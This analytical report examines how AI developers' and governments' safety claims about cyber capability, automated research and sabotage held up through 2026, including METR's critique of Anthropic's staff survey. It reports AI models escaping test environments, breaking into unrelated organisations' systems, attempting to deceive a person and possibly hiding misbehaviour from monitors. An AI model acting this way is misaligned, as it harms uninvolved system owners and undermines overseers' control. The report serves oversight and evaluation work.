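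Sceptics took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 had come out without causing a disaster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and mostly disagreed. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. It estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons of the two models had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were close to the maximum score.

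The sceptics had a better case on finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. AISLE's claim is weaker evidence than the curl result, because recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

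Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported by 21 organisations and found 262 percent more in May than the average for 2025. But Anthropic had given Project Glasswing up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear.

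The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about what the model can do, because OpenAI had been adding safeguards against hacking since February. But the sceptics were right about the head start for defenders. Even if Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5, six months was too long an estimate. Mythos Preview scored 29 percent on CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test in about three months and clearly passed it in five.

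### From High to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, 183 days after the first High rating, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The announcement did not mention any earlier forecast that Critical was close.

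This time, tests soon settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

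This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its High rating, though the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the company described only a few. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest difficulty level.

OpenAI publicly released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections, which it believed sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its reassurance was now based on safeguards, as with Claude Opus 4 and biology.

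### The British test

OpenAI gave its GPT-6.2 models the same Critical rating on 17 November. Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provided outside evidence from tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy had stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike it, contained no weak route for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

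GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78 percent, because at that rate it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The five hours in the headline was the time of its fastest run. The institute had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

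Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out several conditions that limit the result:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they had no passwords.
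- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

All the attempts were also on the same network, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed elsewhere. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. That is reasonable for a simulated network without defenders, but the models could succeed much less often against a company whose staff are watching.

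The institute said its results support the part of OpenAI's Critical rating about new attacks on well-defended targets. The results are good evidence that the models can plan and carry out such an attack on their own. It is more debatable whether Zero Energy was well defended, because it had no people monitoring the network who could disrupt an attack. OpenAI had discounted its own simulated networks in 2025 partly because they lacked such monitoring.

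### Is "soon" better than "not yet"?

| Claim | Notice given | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023: GPT-4 is no better than existing tools at exploiting flaws | No date | After 13 months, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of a set of known flaws | Overtaken without warning |
| OpenAI, November 2025: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below High | "Near future" | After 79 days, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Overtaken as forecast |
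| OpenAI, December 2025: GPT-5.2-Codex is below High | "Near future" | The same rating followed after 49 days | Overtaken as forecast |
| Anthropic, April 2026: no rival will release a model like Mythos Preview for at least six months | Six to 18 months | OpenAI caught up within three weeks to five months, depending on the test | Overtaken without warning, because it lapsed before the earliest date given |
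| OpenAI, on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026: High, not Critical | None mentioned in the August announcement | By 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical for its next model | Overtaken without warning |

Saying "We expect to cross it soon" is more useful than saying only "not yet" because readers then know to check the next model instead of relying on the last result. The forecast may also have helped OpenAI prepare. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach High.

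But "the near future" is barely precise enough to count as a forecast. OpenAI used the same words in November and December, so readers could not tell whether the threshold had come any closer. If reaching it had taken two years, OpenAI could have kept repeating the phrase without being clearly wrong. OpenAI also decides when to release its models and how to rate them, so it was partly forecasting its own decisions.

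Readers would also have struggled to guess how soon "near" was. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. In February, it revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the projected growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection.

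Anthropic's estimate of six to 18 months was wrong, but it was more useful than OpenAI's vaguer warning. Defenders could plan around it, and when GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, they could see that they had less time than they had thought. OpenAI's forecast scores better in the table partly because OpenAI committed to so little. OpenAI could have made the forecast testable by adding a date, such as the end of March 2026, and it would still have been correct.

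## How did claims about AI acting on its own change?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, included early results on whether a model could act on its own. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire money and other resources, and keep people from shutting it down. They found it "ineffective" at replicating itself. The experiments were preliminary and used earlier versions of the model, and OpenAI did not say when to repeat them.

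Developers also worry about a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives three reasons. Very fast technical progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries. A model with dangerous goals could exploit technology it had helped invent. And if AI sped up AI research, many other risks could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

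Reassurances about both abilities have held up better than those about hacking, partly because the threshold for danger is much higher. But the evidence for these reassurances weakened as the models improved, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had missed unauthorized actions by its own models for about three months.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the model was below this threshold, but the company's automated tests could no longer show this. In one set of tasks, such as improving machine-learning code, Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most. Testers call this saturation, meaning the test has become too easy to reveal the model's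 limit. On another set, made up of scaled-down research projects, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions. It asked 16 of them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none thought the model met the threshold. They said it could not manage a loosely defined week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much more productive it made them ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

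The system card is less definite. Some of the same staff thought Opus 4.6 would already reach the threshold with powerful enough scaffolding, and an experimental scaffold had more than doubled its performance on one of the tests.

Anthropic's wording in the risk report also varies. Anthropic writes in the summary that Opus 4.6 is "far from" being able to automate research, but in the main text that it is "not at (or very close to)" that point. It calls the risk "low for the time being" in one passage and "very low" in its overall rating. The differences are small, but they leave the starting level unclear, which makes it harder to tell later whether the risk has risen.

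In other respects, this was one of the more complete reassurances of its time. Anthropic named the model, the harm and the threshold, described its evidence, and said it expected to publish a new report every three to six months. The weakest part was the condition for ending the claim. Anthropic said only that if it became less confident "for any reason" that the model lacked this ability, its risk reports would "need to be made more comprehensive". It named no particular observation that would lead it to withdraw the claim.

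### What METR made of the survey

METR examined this part of the risk report, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 staff had at first given answers that implied more risk than the lowest option. Anthropic sent these five follow-up questions and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

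One of the five never directly answered the question again. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people chose the lowest option after the follow-up and one gave no clear answer. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Still, if only the people with worrying answers are asked to reconsider, the result can only become less worrying.

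The lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was a bigger problem, because someone who thought there was a 45 percent chance would tick the same box as someone who thought there was almost none. A larger survey would not fix this. If a thousand employees had all put the chance at 45 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent, which would let employees report a very low chance.

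METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards lower answers. The introduction described the survey, in effect, as one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold "in or out", and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overestimated the model, which would make their answers more reassuring. But the survey also asked what the model could do with tools that did not exist yet, and METR was especially sceptical that anyone could guess this.

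The remaining objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that a model does not have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous in the way Anthropic described. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It would "likely disagree" if it had to rely on Anthropic's original report alone, but by then its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated any of them.

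### Supported after the fact

Anthropic's claim was probably true in February, but the evidence that justified it arrived later. It is like a builder's claim that a bridge is safe when the bridge opens before anyone has finished the calculations. Three months of traffic without trouble give the claim some support, but that support didn't exist when the first drivers crossed.

The distinction matters because a company has to decide whether to release a model when the public has not yet used it. Months of safe use can show that the decision turned out well, but not that the company had good grounds for it or that the same method will give the right answer next time.

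METR's assessment of a different risk followed the same pattern. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. It added that its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A few months with nothing notable reported is better evidence that Opus 4.6 cannot automate a field of research than that it is not hiding something. If it could automate a field, many users would have tried it, and some would have had good reason to announce their success. But a model that was hiding something would also leave nothing notable to report. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 that a model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months, though it considered this very unlikely.

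The support also came late. METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews of the automated-research claim on 27 April, 20 days after Anthropic announced the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which METR's conclusion did not cover. By the time outsiders had good grounds to believe the reassurance, it no longer applied to Anthropic's best model. If a company keeps a model for its own use, outsiders get no public record of it, even later.

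### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has reported the longest on sabotage, in which a model misuses its access inside an organisation, for example by distorting safety research or planting flaws in code. By February 2026, Anthropic accepted that some of its models had enough access and ability to make sabotage a concern. Its reassurance therefore depended on the models' good behaviour and on safeguards, as well as on the limits of the models' abilities.

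| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk | What it said about later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | The conclusion also covers those that meet certain conditions |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | The argument cannot cover all of them |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | More capable ones will need more rigorous processes |
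| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low | The rating is for present models only |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) came closest to specifying when its conclusion would stop applying. It covered a later model only if that model was within a stated scope. Anthropic (2025) judged that Opus 4.1 was, but that Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not. Both were already on sale when the report came out, so it never covered Anthropic's newest models, though readers could see that it didn't.

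METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed the report's conclusion, including for later models within its scope. METR found the evidence in this report strong enough, unlike the survey four months later. But it thought Opus 4 might be able to reason "instinctively" towards bad ends without writing down anything a monitor could catch. It also wanted Anthropic to specify which pieces of evidence would have changed the conclusion had they come out differently, which would have gone most of the way towards stating when the conclusion would stop holding.

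For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on the model's similarity to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Many people had used Opus 4.5 for important work, and nobody had seen signs of persistent dangerous goals. Anthropic warned that this was "not a fully general form of argument", because it works only if each model is a modest step from the last.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between earlier releases, so the company gave the argument less weight. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant risks for Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low.

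This reassurance is unusually candid, because Anthropic named a weakness in its own work and said when it would start to matter. But Anthropic did not define "more capable" with a number. About two months later, it released Mythos 5, which it called its most capable model yet, and readers could not tell whether the warning applied to it.

In the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic first wrote that the risk "remains" low, although its previous rating had been very low. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to low. Anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary would have thought nothing had changed.

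Anthropic raised the rating in its August report because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that staff were already using heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's individual arguments together still supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz found several of those arguments weak but agreed with the rating.

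On automated research, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on one remaining test, which measured how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 percent and the newer Mythos 5 had scored 50.3 percent, so the test may not be very precise.

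The threshold had also changed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the new one as a doubling of the pace of progress. This partly answers METR's objection, since progress could double without full automation, but it makes the August claim hard to compare with February's. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) "continue[d]" to assess this risk as low and said the model was well below its human researchers. February's overall rating had been very low. Either the risk had gone up at some point, or Anthropic was again using "low" and "very low" interchangeably.

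The August report does have a clear coverage date, 15 July 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside four large developers, has an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Readers can tell from such dates how old the evidence is, but not how long the conclusion should last.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that OpenAI models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations during tests, in some cases after being wrongly told that they had no internet access. In August, the AI Security Institute described unauthorized actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests, including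 an attempt to deceive a real person.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed these cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It placed them at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5. In every case, some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the models in real time, and the models had some route to the internet.

According to IST, Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were affected. In one case, Claude's actions reached fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection to the test. Anthropic described the incidents as a misunderstanding with its outside testing partners.

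### Which claims do the incidents contradict?

None of the incidents that IST describes involved a model that copied itself and kept itself running, which is what the testers of GPT-4 had looked for. The International AI Safety Report's claim from February that AI systems cannot permanently escape human control still stands. But older reassurances also assumed a limit on how long models could work alone, and nobody could now offer that limit as a reason to trust the best models. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than "tens of minutes" without help. The OpenAI models acted on their own for four and a half days, although they came from a different company and acting for that long does not show that they were reliable.

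The incidents are weaker evidence against the claim that models lack persistent dangerous goals. IST concluded that the models seemed to be trying to finish their assigned task, or appear to finish it, rather than pursue a larger aim. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos Preview was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, so this kind of behaviour was not a surprise. One Claude model reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that the setting was staged and went ahead. That could be a serious mistake rather than bad intent, but the action still affected people's systems.

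Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour suffered most. In the August report, it treated the risk from each kind of misbehaviour as a product:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose a company thinks its safeguards prevent 95 percent of the harm, but they prevent only 80 percent. The share they fail to prevent is then 20 percent instead of 5, so the risk is four times as high as the company believed, even though the model has not changed. A failure of monitoring can therefore justify a higher rating even when the incidents did little harm.

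Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had found its own incidents only by reviewing old tests after the news about OpenAI. Anthropic could reply that these tests ran on an outside partner's systems, where a configuration error had left the internet connected, and that it monitors ordinary internal use better. That limits what the incidents show about its monitoring in general. But this is not very reassuring, because companies often test their most capable models with safeguards off, which is when they most need to monitor them.

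The delay also weakens the kind of after-the-fact support METR had relied on. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, but the company did not find it until July. In May or June, the lack of reported incidents would have wrongly suggested that Anthropic's newer models were behaving well. Opus 4.6 was not among the affected models, so METR's conclusions about it may well be right.

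## What did governments say, and when did they change course?

British officials revised their claims about AI as government testers gathered evidence. A new US administration abandoned the order behind a plan to monitor open-weight models, and in 2025 its vice president told other governments that they worried too much about safety. In June 2026, the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

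### What Sunak was reassuring people about

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, gave the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. In its best-remembered line, he said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now".

In Sunak's line, "this" meant the risk that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He had just said it could happen in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and had quoted a warning about extinction. Without that context, the line sounds like a reassurance about AI in general. But he had also warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help criminals carry out cyberattacks, and he offered no such reassurance about those risks.

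The discussion paper Sunak's government published for the summit supports him on loss of control. The government wrote that AI's ability to undermine human control was "not sufficient to pose significant risks", and that no system could yet survive, copy itself and adapt online without help. It also made two reassuring claims that Sunak left out. The effect of current systems on biological and chemical risks was "still limited", and these systems gave hackers only limited help because they often made things up. The government expected both to grow but did not say how fast.

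The paper is less confident than the speech about how much anyone knew. The government warned that models' abilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and that safety testing had no established standards. It also said that the paper was not government policy, so no minister had to defend or update these claims.

Sunak did not say how long his claim would hold either, but he did set up a way to find out when things changed. He said AI companies should not be "marking their own homework" and announced a government institute to test their models. Tests by the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, later provided some of the best evidence that the paper's claim about hacking was out of date. Sunak also used the uncertainty as a reason to delay legislation, asking how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

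### How likely is "unlikely"?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, makes claims that are easier to check. Its assessments cover a stated period and use words that British intelligence analysts have tied to ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means about 25 to 35 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" at least 95 percent.

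In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the NCSC judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to be developed in the period to 2027. On the scale the agency uses, "unlikely" means a chance of nearly one in three, so readers who don't know the scale could easily find the judgment more reassuring than it is. In the next sentence, the NCSC wrote, without giving a likelihood, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". By the agency's own estimate, that statement has about a 30 percent chance of being wrong, because fully automated attacks would not need anyone in the loop.

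The scale also makes one wrong forecast weak evidence against the NCSC. About three in ten of the events that the agency calls unlikely should happen. Suppose a critic believes it underestimates AI and that six in ten will happen. One such event would favour the critic's view by only two to one (0.6 ÷ 0.3). Five such events in a row would favour it by 32 to one, but the 2024 and 2025 assessments use "unlikely" only once each.

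The end dates are ambiguous. NCSC's earlier assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out on 24 January 2024. It covers "the next two years", which it also describes as "to 2025", so the period must include nearly all of 2025. Read the same way, "to 2027" means to the end of 2027. But the 2024 assessment's main reassurance, that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were "unlikely to be realised before 2025", covered only the eleven months to the end of 2024, and the next assessment appeared four months after that.

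The 2024 assessment also came close to stating an ending condition. The NCSC assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI and said this assumption "should be kept under review". However, it defined transformative AI as AI with a transformative impact on society, so a breakthrough that mattered only to hackers might not have counted.

### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

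The forecast for 2024 seems to have been correct, since no publicly known attack that year clearly contradicts it. But the NCSC did not define "more advanced uses", and states rarely reveal which tools their hackers use.

A more detailed prediction was less accurate. The NCSC expected that over two years AI would give novices no help with lateral movement, which means spreading through a network after breaking in. By November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could pass most of OpenAI's simulated network exercises. Its safeguards may have kept novices from using this ability, but "no uplift" probably underestimated the help the model could give them.

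In 2025, the NCSC correctly expected AI to get better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which GPT-6 Astra did the following year. Its forecast about fully automated attacks is harder to score, because three events each came close to contradicting it:

- Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. People still made the main decisions, as the NCSC had expected.
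- The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no human directing them, but nobody had intended the attack. The NCSC was writing about deliberate attackers.
- GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed a deliberate attack alone, but on the AI Security Institute's simulated network.

No publicly known case seems to combine a real target, a deliberate attacker and a model working alone, so the forecast has held so far, though narrowly.

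The NCSC was less accurate about who would benefit. In May 2025, it wrote that in the near term only highly capable states, with enough money, training data and expertise, could use AI's full potential in advanced attacks. But AI companies paid for the training and then sold access to the models, so attackers no longer need a state's budget, though they do have to get around the safeguards.

### From "unlikely" to "out of date"

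The NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) and in its annual review, published on 3 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *NCSC annual review* that the agency now thought it highly likely that by 2028 attackers would have hit some of the country's critical infrastructure with ransomware, using AI-powered malware. The agency thought it less probable, though still "likely", that attackers would use AI to exploit old technology at scale across that infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

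The NCSC's new forecasts describe different events from those it had called unlikely in 2025. An attack can use AI-powered malware while people direct every step, so readers cannot tell from them how far the NCSC had changed its mind about full automation. The ransomware forecast will also be hard to check unless the victim discloses the attack and investigators can show that AI was involved.

The review also contains evidence for the view that the danger is exaggerated. Constantin reports that most successful attacks still used familiar methods, and that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and stolen or misused accounts. But this figure doesn't show whether AI helped the attackers. The NCSC had expected AI to help novices most with phishing, so AI-assisted attacks could rise without changing the figure.

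Four weeks later, after the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency warned organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC's own May 2025 assessment is old enough to fall under that warning.

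The agency wrote that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. That phrase has no fixed meaning on the NCSC's scale, since "possible" covers almost any probability and "likely" starts at 55 percent.

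The NCSC also gave defenders a rough date to plan around, as Anthropic did with its estimate of six to 18 months. KBY Technologies explains that the AI Security Institute's work suggests open-weight models are four to six months behind the best ones, so the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would give January to March 2027.

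### The report that Sunak proposed

In the same speech, Sunak proposed a global panel of experts that would publish a "State of AI Science" report, modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. The report became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 and second in February 2026.

The experts' account of biological risk changed considerably between the first and second editions. In the first, they noted that one company had raised its rating from low to medium, but stressed that making a real weapon still took substantial resources and expertise. By the second, several companies could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. The experts' judgement on loss of control changed little. In 2025 they described a broad consensus that current AI lacked the necessary abilities, and in 2026 they still thought so, but noted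 some improvement.

Bengio and colleagues also published two shorter updates in late 2025, because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. Regular publication gives readers a reason to expect a newer version and look for it, which Sunak's "right now" did not. But the second edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so its account of hacking soon lacked the most important development of the year.

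### An American plan to watch for danger

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

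In practice, NTIA's finding on open-weight models meant no restrictions for now. The agency summarised it that way in its fact sheet, which advised against restricting "currently available systems" (NTIA, 2024). It did not find that the models were safe. The finding was also less balanced than it sounds, because hardly any evidence could show that restrictions would *never* be appropriate.

The government paired its "not yet" with a plan for finding out when the answer had changed. It would first collect evidence, including by supporting research and, where appropriate, requiring audits. It would also develop indicators and thresholds, then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models took to match the best closed ones. If the risks had grown, it could restrict access to some models or take other measures.

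The lag can give the government advance warning. If open models are six months behind closed ones, the government has about six months to decide what to do after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. NTIA warned that without such monitoring, evidence that would justify restrictions might appear only after a company had developed or released a dangerous model, when it could be too late to act.

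Another weakness of the plan was that NTIA measured "marginal" risk, meaning the risk that open-weight models add beyond existing technology, including closed models. This avoids attributing existing dangers to open models, but the baseline can move, as it can with uplift. If closed models become more dangerous first, an equally capable open model may seem to add little risk.

The government carried out only parts of the plan. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, less than six months after the report. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and assigned the testing of advanced AI for national security risks to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That September, the centre published tests comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. These tests were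 a form of monitoring, but they were largely about competition with China. There seem to be no published thresholds that outsiders could use to judge when the government should change its position on open-weight models.

### Vance and Sacks in 2025

JD Vance, the US vice president, told the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that heavy regulation could kill a promising industry just as it was taking off, and that established companies might want safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The line that drew the most attention, as transcribed by the *Spectator*, was that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

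Vance argued about priorities and the costs of regulation, and did not say that AI was harmless. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him as saying that his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". Because his argument was not about what models could do, no later test result could prove it false. That makes it harder to check than Sunak's reassurance, which rested on a factual claim about current systems.

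David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a more factual argument in a post on X in August 2025. People who feared a rapid take-off had predicted that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Sacks observed that the leading models instead performed about equally well, and that companies kept overtaking one another. He concluded that the predictions of doom had been wrong.

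His observation has held up fairly well. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within months, depending on the test. But it supports a narrower conclusion than he drew, because AI can become dangerous without any company pulling far ahead. When rivals are close, several reach a dangerous ability at around the same time, and it is harder for any one of them to hold a model back.

### What changed in 2026?

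Sixteen months after Vance's speech, the administration started to intervene in the release of particular models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

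The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, so the administration could still say it opposed licensing AI. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. A company may not regard early access as entirely voluntary when it has just seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days.

The action against Anthropic worked only because the company had kept control of its models' weights. The Commerce Department could not have forced the withdrawal of an open-weight model in the same way.

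The jump in AI models' hacking ability most likely explains the change, since the order came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check which abilities concern the government or what result would lead it to block a model. They also cannot tell whether officials think they were wrong in 2025 or think the facts have changed since.

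### Evidence, events or a change of government?

| Claim | Period given | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023: loss of control is not worth losing sleep over | "Right now" | Models took unauthorised actions in 2026, but none is known to have escaped control for good | Held so far |
| UK government, October 2023: AI gives hackers limited help | None, though it expected the help to increase | By 2026, models could complete simulated attacks alone | Overtaken without warning |
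| NCSC, January 2024: more advanced uses in hacking are unlikely | Before 2025 | No clear public counterexample in 2024 | Held |
| NTIA, July 2024: too little evidence to restrict open-weight models | None, but with a plan for monitoring | A new president revoked the order behind the study | Replaced |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely | To 2027 | Models managed one in a test, but no attacker is known to have done so | Held so far |

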